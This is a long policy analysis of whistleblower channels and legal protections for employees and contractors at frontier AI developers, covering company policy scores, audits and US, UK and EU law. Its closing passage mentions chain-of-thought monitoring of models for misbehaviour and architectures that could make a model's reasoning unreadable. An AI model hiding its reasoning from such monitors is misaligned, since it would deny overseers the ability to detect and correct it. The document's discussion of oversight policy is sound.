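The Future of Life Institute scores reporting policies on 29 items, each from 0 to 10, which it drew mostly from international standards and European law. It averages them in five groups:

- **Channels:** who may report, what they may report, how, and to whom.
- **Protection:** confidentiality, bans on retaliation, and exceptions to gagging clauses.
- **Investigation:** an impartial recipient, deadlines, expertise and appeals.
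- **Governance:** training, record-keeping, outside audits and measures of whether the system works.
- **AI-specific:** protection for reports of broken safety commitments, deceived evaluators or poor risk management.

The overall score is the average of the five groups. The group scores below are from July 2026.

| Company | Overall, Nov 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Channels | Protection | Investigation | Governance | AI-specific |
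|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | not scored | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

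The order of the top three companies means very little. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta full marks for two-way anonymous reporting. By July 2026, three of the four had dropped to zero on this measure, including OpenAI, whose policy plainly offers such reporting. Restoring OpenAI's marks would raise its overall score to about 5.6, level with Google.

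The scores also measure disclosure as much as quality, because a company gets no points where the Future of Life Institute has no information. Meta's total more than doubled after it answered the institute's survey, which it had apparently not done for the previous edition. Google led in November 2025, although the institute noted that it had no public whistleblowing policy. In its survey response, Google said it did have one and pointed to its code of conduct. Much of Google's score therefore rests on its account of internal documents that outsiders cannot read.

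A company can also score well on its policy while its contracts discourage employees from reporting. In July 2026 Google received 9 out of 10 for stating that gagging clauses cannot prevent reports about safety. Three months later Andreas Kirsch published the contract term that barred him from criticising Google for life. Google may well have had both a general ban and an exception for safety reports, but an employee who remembers the ban and has never seen the exception will keep quiet. The institute's reviewers thought Meta had undermined a reasonable policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against a former director.

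The zeros for governance look more reliable. Only Meta scored above zero, and only for training. No company showed that it measures whether its channel works or that it lets an outsider audit the channel.

xAI told the 2025 survey that its policy covers violations of law. It did not claim to cover breaches of its own safety framework, so the engineer's report of a skipped test might not qualify unless a statute required the test. It allowed anonymous reports but specified no technical means of keeping them anonymous.

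DeepSeek and Z.ai have no public whistleblowing policy, and Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on the subject. A score of zero therefore does not prove that their employees have no way to report concerns. Alibaba's code of ethics tells staff to report to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation. But in 2021, after the company had ignored her internal complaints, an employee said publicly that her manager and a client had sexually assaulted her. Alibaba dismissed the manager, but later dismissed her too, accusing her of spreading false information, along with ten colleagues who had publicised the case.

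### What outsiders can see and what insiders believe

AIWI grades companies only on how much they reveal. At Level 0, a company says it has a policy and gives a contact address. At Level 1, it publishes the policy itself, including whom it protects, how investigations work and when the reporter will hear back. At Level 2, it publishes evidence of how the system performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and whether staff trust it.

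OpenAI reached Level 1 in October 2024, after a public dispute over its exit agreements. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with its partial policy. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral have published fragments at most. No AI developer has reached Level 2, although Anthropic has committed to monitoring its reporting system and to internal and external reviews. Companies in other industries disclose more. In a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies that AIWI cites, 54 per cent published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. AIWI's founder told Transformer that one AI company, which he did not name, had responded to the campaign for publication with a cease-and-desist letter.

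Staff may not have read a reporting policy even if their company has published it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier developers and found that many did not know or understand their company's system. In its anonymous survey, one person felt badly informed about the procedures and added that "it feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using the official channels and thought dismissal less likely. A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone took the training on internal whistleblowing. If that is right, training meant as a safeguard also gave managers a way to spot potential complainers.

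The comments cannot show how common the distrust is, because AIWI does not report how many people it asked or what share held each view, and because people who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to a group that supports whistleblowers. But they do identify faults that a company could fix in a week, for instance by training everyone at once so that attendance reveals nothing.

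### Nuclear power's employee concerns programmes

American nuclear plants have run internal reporting systems since the 1980s. A worker who finds a leaking valve or a missing signature normally enters it in the plant's corrective action programme, a database in which one plant may log thousands of problems a year. If she does not trust her supervisor, she can go to the employee concerns programme, an office outside the ordinary chain of command that investigates confidential reports. She can also go straight to the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and her employer must display a notice of this right.

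The regulator calls such a report an allegation and normally acknowledges it in writing within 30 days. A review board then decides whether to send inspectors or ask the company to investigate and report back. The board avoids asking the company if doing so might expose the worker or if the allegation concerns the managers who would respond. Finally, the regulator sends the worker its findings in writing.

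The commission publishes counts of allegations for individual plants. It received several hundred allegations a year in the 2010s and fewer in the early 2020s. The drop is hard to interpret because several reactors closed and the pandemic kept many workers off site. It could reflect fewer problems, fewer people to see them or less willingness to report them, so the commission also interviews staff.

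Employees have not always trusted their company's reporting programme. At the Millstone plant in Connecticut, the engineer George Galatis warned for years about how the plant unloaded its spent fuel. In October 1996 the regulator ordered Millstone's owner to bring in an independent organisation to oversee its handling of employees' concerns. Twenty years later the regulator warned the Tennessee Valley Authority that operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns, although the authority had an employee concerns programme.

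AI developers could copy the corrective action database without waiting for a law. If every team routinely logged failed, late and missing tests, the engineer's discovery would be one entry among hundreds, and the engineer would not need courage to record it. Developers cannot reproduce the regulator's role on their own. Nuclear inspectors work at every operating plant and can compare what employees tell them with what they see themselves. At an AI company, the people running the channel are usually the only ones who can check whether it works.

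### Whether more reports mean less misconduct

In the largest study of the question, companies with more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits, although managers often take a rising number of reports as bad news. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies in 2020, using records from NAVEX, the hotline provider that Anthropic also uses. An increase of one standard deviation in reporting was associated with 6.9 per cent fewer lawsuits and 20.4 per cent less paid in settlements over the following three years.

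The study is observational, so it cannot show that the reports prevented the lawsuits. A well-run company may break fewer laws and also encourage its staff to speak up. The outcome measure also includes only misconduct that someone outside the company caught. Most hotline reports concern ordinary workplace matters, which happen often enough to reveal statistical patterns. A catastrophic failure of an AI model would be too rare to appear in data like these.

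AIWI cites a survey of more than 1,200 companies by EQS, in which a third of those that had lost money through misconduct said their reporting channels had uncovered over 80 per cent of the loss. This figure deserves more caution, because EQS sells reporting systems and the companies were estimating their own losses. Still, none of this research supports treating few reports as a sign of good behaviour.

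### A short audit

An inspectorate, an investor or a board member could test a developer's channel in a few weeks. The documents to request are:

1. The full reporting policy for each country, with every internal policy it refers to.
2. Standard employment and severance agreements, including any non-disparagement clauses (terms that forbid a person to criticise the company).
3. The reporting line of whoever runs the channel, and the name of the person who sets her pay.
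4. The contract with the hotline provider, to see what information about senders the company can obtain.
5. A sample of closed cases with the names removed, and the board minutes that discuss them.

The fifth item is the most useful to an auditor because it shows what happened after somebody used the channel. Companies will resist handing it over, and they have some reason to, because people can sometimes be identified even after their names are removed. An auditor could instead read the files on the company's premises and take no copies.

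The company should also publish yearly figures on the channel, such as the number of reports by subject, the share made anonymously, the median time to a first reply and to an outcome, and the share that led to a change. It should add the number of retaliation complaints and the proportion of reporters with known identities who left within a year. A staff survey can show how many people know about the channel and would use it. A small developer could combine two years of figures so that nobody can trace a number to a person.

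The auditor should then send a test report, much as Lewis Bohn wanted inspectors to stage dummy violations of a disarmament treaty. With the agreement of one independent director, she submits an anonymous message through the hotline saying that the release record for a named model lists a test that does not appear in the computing log. She plants a matching discrepancy in a copy of the records, so that no real release is at risk and no employee is suspected. She notes how long the reply takes, whether anyone presses her to identify herself, whether the case reaches someone who can read the log, and whether that person finds the discrepancy. A second message should accuse a senior executive, to see who receives it. Staff may resent the exercise, so the company should announce in advance that tests will happen, without giving dates.

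The auditor should worry if the company says it has received no reports. In NAVEX's benchmarks, the typical volume is about 1.5 reports a year per 100 employees, so a developer with 3,000 staff would expect around 45. If it received none, its staff almost certainly do not know about the channel or do not trust it.

A year without safety reports is weak evidence that the channel is failing. If a working channel would bring in two such reports a year on average, the chance of a year with none is about 14 per cent, but the chance of three such years in a row is only about 1 in 400. An auditor should also ask where else staff raise problems. At a company where engineers openly dispute test results in meetings and managers record what they did about it, the formal channel may go unused because few people need it. If staff don't raise problems in meetings either, the auditor should interview the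 people who run the tests.

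## Protecting the reporter by law

A company can break its own promise not to retaliate, and if the dispute stays inside the company, its own staff decide whether it did. A protection statute lets the reporter take the dispute to a court, a tribunal or a government agency. The statute rarely stops a manager from dismissing her, but it gives her a claim afterwards, provided that its wording covers her, what she reported and the person she told.

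### What a statute has to settle

Lawmakers who draft such a statute have eight things to decide:

1. Who counts as a reporter. Some laws cover only employees, while others add contractors, former staff, volunteers or relatives.
2. What the report may be about, which can be breaches of law alone or lawful dangers as well.
3. How sure the reporter must be.
4. Who may receive the report.
5. Which reprisals the law bans. Besides dismissal, these can include threats, blacklisting and ending a contractor's work.
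6. Who has to prove what.
7. What a successful claimant receives.
8. Whether a contract can take the protection away.

The reporter has to meet all of the first four conditions. Even if she reports a covered danger to the right agency, she gets no protection if the law doesn't cover her type of worker.

"Good faith" usually requires only honesty. "Reasonable cause to believe" also requires that a sensible person with the same knowledge could have reached the same view, even if it turns out to be wrong. California's SB 53 uses both standards. An employee may use her company's anonymous line if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation applies only if she has reasonable cause. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that someone who reports honestly but carelessly, and whose name then leaks, has used the line properly but has no claim under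 the section that bans retaliation.

The burden of proof often decides the case, because employers seldom write down that they dismissed someone for reporting. Under SB 53, the employee must first show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the developer's action against her. The developer must then prove, by the much stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. A tester with three years of good appraisals who reports a danger in May and loses her job in June could probably meet the first test. The developer would then need strong evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

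### A tester with a dangerous result

Suppose a self-employed tester works under contract for a frontier AI developer. She finds that a new model, with its safeguards off, gives expert help with making a biological weapon. The company records her result accurately and then lets several hundred of its researchers use the model in that state. No law forbids this, the company's safety framework allows it, and the company files every document the authorities require. The tester thinks a researcher could misuse the model or a thief could copy it, so she tells a regulator, and the company ends her contract.

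She is a difficult case for two reasons. She is a contractor, and the danger she reports is lawful.

### California's two laws

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, protects any employee who has reasonable cause to believe that she is reporting a breach of federal, state or local law. The law applies even if making such reports is part of her job, according to the text quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026). Ganz and Koch (2026) warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that where a statute lacks such a provision, an employer may argue that a safety researcher was merely doing her job, not blowing the whistle.

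SB 53, which the governor approved on 29 September 2025 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025), extended whistleblower protection to reports of dangers that break no law. The whistleblower section, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), protects a "covered employee" who reports that the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to people's health or safety, provided that the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must arise from the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

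Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* also lists exclusions from the definition. One is for risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, so the tester's company might argue that a textbook contains whatever the model told her. Another is for lawful activity by the federal government, which excludes much military use of AI.

The tester does not meet SB 53's first requirement, because the law covers only employees. An earlier draft also covered contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, but a California Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of contractors among the later changes. She could still argue that she is legally an employee, which LawAI thinks might work for contractors who serve one company full-time for long periods. California's Labor Code generally presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves three things,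 one of which is that the work lies outside its usual business. An AI developer would struggle to prove that about testing models. But the presumption has exceptions, including some for professionals and for dealings between businesses, and she would not learn whether one applied until after she had lost the contract.

An employee might also be unprotected because of her role. A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI notes that a court could read this to mean a few people on the safety team or everyone with any responsibility for security. An accountant who discovers that the company has cancelled the budget for guarding the model would probably not be covered. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights, either by putting up posters or in writing each year. If a company chooses written notice, employees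 can find out whether it considers them covered before they report anything.

Protection also depends on who receives the report. Under SB 53, a covered employee may report a danger that breaks no law to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to deal with it. California's Office of Emergency Services is not on this list, although companies must send their own reports of critical incidents there. An employee who sent her report to that office because companies do could lose the law's protection.

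A developer that promises less in its published framework also leaves its employees with fewer violations they can safely report. Under SB 53, a large developer that fails to comply with its framework breaks the law and can pay up to $1 million per violation. If the framework had promised to keep such a model away from staff, every employee, including the accountant, could have reported the broken promise under section 1102.5.

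### New York and Britain

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader on both points that are a problem for the tester. Since 2022 it has covered individual contractors who work in an employer's business and have no employees. It protects reports of a breach of the law, and also reports of an activity that the worker reasonably believes "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), which advises employers, lists section 740 among the laws under which someone could sue after losing a job for questioning a company's AI safeguards.

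The tester must, however, make a good-faith effort to tell the company before going to a public body. The law waives this step in some cases, for example if she reasonably believes that there is an imminent and serious danger to public health or safety, or that her supervisor already knows and will not act. Her test report probably counts as telling the company about the result. It is less clear that the report also covers the danger of giving researchers access, so she would be wise to first send the company a short email about that danger.

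In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects a worker who reasonably believes that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrong. One of these is that the health or safety of any individual "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger need not involve a breach of the law, and a risk to one person is enough. But in *Kraus v Penna*, a 2003 case about legal obligations, the Employment Appeal Tribunal took "likely" to mean more probable than not. If tribunals apply the same reading to safety, a tester who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of a catastrophe has a weak claim to protection, although almost anyone would want a regulator to know about the risk.

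Whether the Act covers a tester depends on her contract. She is a worker if she has to do the testing herself and the company is not simply a client of her business. The Act also covers people an agency supplies on terms they do not set. It probably does not cover a consultant with several clients and her own standard terms.

British law sets stricter conditions as the audience widens. A worker who tells her employer needs only the reasonable belief already described. If she tells a regulator, it must be one the government has prescribed for the subject, and she must also reasonably believe that the allegation is substantially true. Britain has no general AI regulator, and the nearest fit appears to be the Health and Safety Executive, whose remit includes dangers to the public from people's work. If she tells a newspaper, she must meet further conditions, including not acting for personal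 gain. Unless the failure is exceptionally serious, she must normally also have told her employer or a regulator first, or have good reason to fear reprisals or the destruction of evidence.

Section 43J of the Act makes any term in an agreement between a worker and her employer void in so far as it purports to stop her making a protected disclosure, including terms in settlements of legal claims. A lifetime ban on criticism like the one that Andreas Kirsch published would therefore not prevent a protected report to a regulator, but it could still apply to an unflattering interview. A void term can also frighten a worker who does not know that it is void. SB 53 is stronger on this point because it forbids the developer to enter into such a contract, so the company breaks the law even if it never enforces the term.

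### The European Union

The EU Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Since 2 August 2026, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026), it has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general AI models, had opened an online tool for anonymous reports in November 2025. For about eight months, people who used the tool could not, in many cases, rely on the Directive if their employer found out.

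The Directive covers the self-employed, subcontractors' staff, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives whom the employer might punish instead. The tester may go straight to the authority without telling the company, and a report through the AI Office's tool qualifies. Once she shows that she reported and then suffered harm, the law presumes retaliation unless the company proves it acted for another reason. These rights cannot be waived by contract.

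The Directive protects the tester only if she reports a breach, which it defines as conduct that is unlawful or that defeats the object or purpose of the rules. The AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so she could argue that giving hundreds of people a model without safeguards defeats that purpose even if it complies with the letter of the Act. Relying on that argument would put her career at risk. The Directive does protect her if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke the Act, even if she was wrong. A tester who knows that no rule forbids the deployment therefore has less protection than a colleague who reasonably but mistakenly believes that one does.

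The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models partly fills the gap. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that signed it, but Meta did not. Signatories promised not to retaliate against "any person" who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, if she learned it through work for the company and has reasonable grounds to believe it. That wording covers contractors and does not require a breach. But the promise is made to the regulator, and the tester probably could not sue to enforce it herself.

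According to Kodama and Chen, the Directive protects only people whose contracts come under EU law. A tester in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but if her company then ends her contract, she will have to rely on Californian law.

### The federal bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI workers. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025. It would solve both of the tester's problems, because it covers independent contractors as well as current and former employees, and its definition of an "AI violation" includes any failure "to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security. She could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or a member of Congress, and would need only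 a reasonable belief that there was a violation. The bill also covers security lapses that might let someone steal the most advanced systems, which was part of her worry.

The bill leaves a gap for workers employed by outside firms. Under the bill, an employer is whoever pays the worker for her work. If the worker in the example were employed by a specialist testing firm, the firm could not punish her for reporting. But nothing would obviously prevent the developer from cancelling the firm's contract, because the developer pays the firm and not her. The firm would know this before she sent anything. Ganz and Koch recommend expressly covering outside evaluators and replacing "individuals" with "persons", which in American statutes includes companies.

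Congress had not passed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as of 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Twenty-two groups had written to the chairman of the responsible Senate committee to support the bill, according to *Support grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an undated statement from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. In June 2026, Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) called this its best chance of a vote. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block (KUNC, *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work*, 2026). If the bill does not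 pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 as a state senator and wants federal whistleblower protection for AI workers, will join the House. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that the scope and timing of any AI law are uncertain because the other party holds the White House.

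Federal politicians have meanwhile tried to weaken state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to challenge "onerous" ones and to consider withholding grants from states that have them (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but Congress can override one. The Great American AI Act, a draft that two House members published in June 2026, would override for three years state laws on how developers build models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that, in the view of one sponsor's office, these include the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The draft also has its own whistleblower protections.

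A federal override could harm whistleblowers without mentioning them. Section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code would probably survive because it is a general employment law. But if Congress cancelled the duty to follow a published safety framework, a Californian who reported that a developer had broken its framework would no longer be reporting a breach of state law.

### Where the tester stands

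| Law | Does it cover her? | Does it cover a lawful danger? | May she tell a regulator? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Only if a court treats her as an employee | No | Yes, any government agency | No protection |
| California, SB 53 | Only if a court treats her as a covered employee | Yes, above a high threshold and from listed causes | The attorney general or a federal authority | Probably none |
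| New York, section 740 | Yes, as an individual contractor | Yes, if substantial and specific | Yes, normally after trying to tell the company | Protection |
| Britain, Employment Rights Act | Depends on her contract | Yes, if harm is likely | Yes, one prescribed for the subject | Uncertain |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Yes | Only if it defeats the purpose of the rules, or she reasonably believes there is a breach | Yes, directly | Probably none if she knows that no rule was broken |
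| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes, if it is a systemic risk | Yes | A company's promise, with no clear right to sue |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Protection if Congress passes it |

The strength of the reporter's legal claim depends more on where she works than on what she found. She has a good claim in New York but probably has no claim in California, where much of the industry is.

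### How wide the protection should be

Advocates want the law to protect employees who report dangers that break no law, because legislators have written few rules about AI. Wilson, Gibson and colleagues (2025) report in *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* that courts in 44 states can protect employees dismissed for acting in the public interest, but have required them to identify a specific statutory violation. Some AI employees have therefore presented their concerns as securities fraud, arguing that a company misleads investors when it breaks public promises about safety, but this argument fails if the company made no such promises.

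The argument for covering contractors is that developers often hire outsiders to attack and evaluate their models. A panel convened by California's governor recommended including them, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections*, which describes bargaining with industry in the last weeks before SB 53 passed. The earlier draft covered contractors, but the enacted law does not. The enacted law also lowered the casualty threshold from 100 people to 50 and expressly bans contracts that prevent reporting, which the draft did not. The final version is better than the draft for employees on safety teams but worse for nearly everyone else who might find a danger.

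Companies have two main worries about wider laws. The first is that employees will disclose secrets. LawAI warns that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a competitor could hire one well-placed employee and learn how to copy it, and a public account of a dangerous capability might help somebody reproduce it. Wilson and colleagues reply that few whistleblowers have revealed trade secrets in practice, and that a finding of danger need not include the method behind it. Both points can be true, but a report made only to officials would cause much less of the harm LawAI describes than a public one.

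The second worry is that a vague word like "danger" will produce more complaints than anyone can handle. Debevoise tells employers that some complaints will be vague or inflammatory, and whistleblowers with valid concerns may not know what else the company had to weigh. The tester might not know, for example, that the researchers use the model only on machines with no outside connection. The firm still advises investigating every complaint, since an otherwise baseless one can contain a legitimate point.

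Some broad standards are already in use. Federal law has for decades protected federal employees who report a "substantial and specific danger", and Sayidali and colleagues note that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Illinois protects all its employees on similar terms if they act in good faith. An AI office might still struggle to apply such a standard, because dangers from AI are harder to assess than a blocked fire exit. But the federal bill offers no reward for reporting, so people have one less reason to submit speculative claims.

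LawAI suggests a compromise that accepts the broad standard but narrows the audience. The law would protect anyone who believes in good faith that she is reporting a substantial and specific danger, but lawmakers could limit that protection to reports made to a designated government office or hotline that can keep secrets. This addresses the first worry well but makes the second worse for that office, which would need staff who can interpret test results. A reporter whom the office ignores would also have no other protected route.

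British law suggests a way to keep the compromise and soften that fault. A statute could protect any reasonable report of danger made to the company or the office. If the office did not answer within a month, the statute could also protect a report to a second recipient, such as a congressional committee with cleared staff. Protecting disclosure to the press as a last resort is more divisive, even among advocates. AIWI's proposed amendments to the federal bill would protect public disclosure when other reporting has failed or is futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Ganz and AIWI's founder, Koch, advise against seeking this protection in America because it has no precedent there.

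Contractors seem to me the easier half of the dispute, and the case for leaving them out is weak.

A tester who signed the same confidentiality terms as an employee and saw the same result is no more likely than the employee to leak it. Extending legal protection to testers adds few complaints, because only people who have worked on the models could make them.

### When the remedy comes too late

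Even a reporter whom the law clearly covers has to prove retaliation after she has already been punished. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the discrimination. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages other staff from speaking up. Ganz and Koch recommend presuming retaliation whenever an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report, as California already does for some kinds of complaint. The presumption helps, but an employer can avoid it by waiting until the 90 days have passed.

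Delay does more harm. John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing, used the procedure for aviation workers, in which the Labor Department investigates first. The statute gives the department 60 days to investigate, but Wilson and colleagues report that it took nearly four years, and that three more passed before lawyers questioned Barnett under oath. He killed himself while that questioning was still under way. An AI developer could release many models during a delay that long.

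The AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses the same aviation procedure but also lets the worker take the case to federal court, with a jury, if the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days. Legal 500 highlights the bill's six-year limit for bringing a claim. That limit applies to the lawsuit, and the worker has to complain to the department first. The aviation procedure allows 90 days for that complaint, so a worker who relied on the six-year limit could miss the earlier deadline and lose her case.

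A court order that keeps the worker in her job while the case continues would be more useful than compensation years later, and SB 53 provides for one. The judge must grant suitable relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the developer broke the law, and must consider whether the dismissal would frighten other employees. The order takes effect without waiting for an appeal. British tribunals can order an employer to keep paying a dismissed employee until the hearing, but she must apply within seven days, and contractors cannot apply. The federal bill does not provide for such a court order, and AIWI wants Congress to add one. The bill's borrowed procedure does let the Labor Department order temporary reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause, but that helps little if the finding takes years.

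Foreign staff may have to leave the country before they can sue. A skilled worker on an H-1B visa needs an employer's sponsorship to stay. If she loses her job, she generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave. Suppose a company dismisses her on 1 March and she complains to the Labor Department the same day. Her 60 days end on 30 April, but under the federal bill she could not go to court until 28 August. If she had to leave, she could pursue the case from abroad, but the company's lawyers would know that she would lose her home and perhaps her career in America before any judge looked at it.

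Ganz and Koch propose letting such a worker stay temporarily if there is reasonable cause to believe that the conduct she reported occurred. This would work only if someone could decide this within the 60 days. A quick order reinstating her would also let her stay, without any change to immigration law, which is another reason for the federal bill to provide for such orders.

The sums are also small for companies of this size. California's labour commissioner can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for retaliation. A large developer under SB 53 has revenue above $500 million a year, which is more than $10,000 every 11 minutes. The worker's own lawsuit is a stronger deterrent, and the federal bill would give her twice her lost pay. But if a court counted only salary, doubling it might only replace what she lost. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures of about $557,000 a year for a typical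 engineer at Anthropic, of which 44 to 57 per cent is equity. Twice the salary part is $479,000 to $624,000. Ganz and Koch think courts would probably count lost equity, and want the statute to say so. They would also set fines as a share of revenue and make individual managers criminally liable for retaliation.

None of these remedies requires anyone to act on the report itself. LawAI observes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change course, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on catastrophic risk that grew out of the Great American AI Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Until an official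 has such a power, the tester could win her case in New York and recover her lost income while the researchers continued to use the model.

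## Separating trade secrets from reportable dangers

The tester who goes to a regulator in New York has to describe the model to explain the danger. The regulator will want to know what she asked it, how good the answers were and which safeguards were off, and the company may regard all of that as confidential. Some of it should stay secret, since a full transcript could help somebody make the weapon. A reporting system therefore needs rules about who may receive which information, based on why it is secret.

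### Four kinds of secrecy

A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to hide. An employee who wrongly discloses one can face a lawsuit or even criminal charges, as LawAI explains. AI developers' most closely guarded secrets include their model architectures, the internal designs that determine how a model processes information. Trade-secret law mostly affects what evidence an employee can include in a report. She can usually say that a danger exists, but she may not be free to attach the document that proves it.

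Contracts can restrict disclosure of much more than trade secrets. A confidentiality agreement may cover the date of a test or the name of a supplier, and a non-disparagement clause can apply even when every fact behind the criticism is public. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these terms against whistleblowers, but an employee has to decide whether to speak long before a court rules.

The government decides what information is classified, and the company cannot give permission to disclose it. An employee who discloses it to the wrong person can go to prison. The recipient normally needs both a security clearance and an official need to know, which rules out most of the people an employee would think of telling.

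Compartmentalisation works earlier than the other three because it keeps the employee from learning the fact. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee during the Second World War, young women ran the machines that separated uranium by keeping a needle on a dial within set limits. Most found out what the plant was for when newspapers reported the bombing of Hiroshima. An AI engineer could similarly spend a year making a model better at reading aerial photographs without knowing whether the customer surveys crops or selects targets.

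Developers have good reasons to divide up knowledge, since a thief or spy who recruits one employee then gets only one piece. Even METR, a non-profit that assesses the risks of AI models, does this. *How We Protect Confidential Information* (METR, 2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most METR staff.

A company could keep its compartments and still let people report what they see. It could write a short statement of purpose for each restricted project, show it to everyone on the project and file a copy with the inspectorate. It could also appoint one officer with access to every compartment. In the skipped biological-weapons test case, the officer could compare the log with the release record even if no other employee could see both. But the officer would also become the most valuable person in the company for a spy to recruit.

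### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The dispute is unusually hard to settle because the alleged secret and the alleged danger are about the same thing.

Current models work through a problem by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which people or software can check for signs of misbehaviour. In a 2025 paper, Balesni, Korbak and their co-authors urged developers to keep this reasoning readable. New architectures might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so asking whether the reasoning is still readable means asking about the architecture.

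The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of what followed. In the summer of 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid the more opaque designs. By August, Balesni and others had written a similar proposal inside OpenAI. Balesni discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and also shared it with Greenblatt. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he removed the company's secrets before sharing the proposal.

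Korbak had a different reason to be in touch with Greenblatt. He was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, and METR had hired Greenblatt to help read the logs. Korbak had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators spent six days on site. Korbak and Greenblatt messaged each other on OpenAI's own system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

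On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's latest model used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report confused. Within weeks the company began a leak investigation, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the researchers had set their messages with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings at the same hour and dismissed them.

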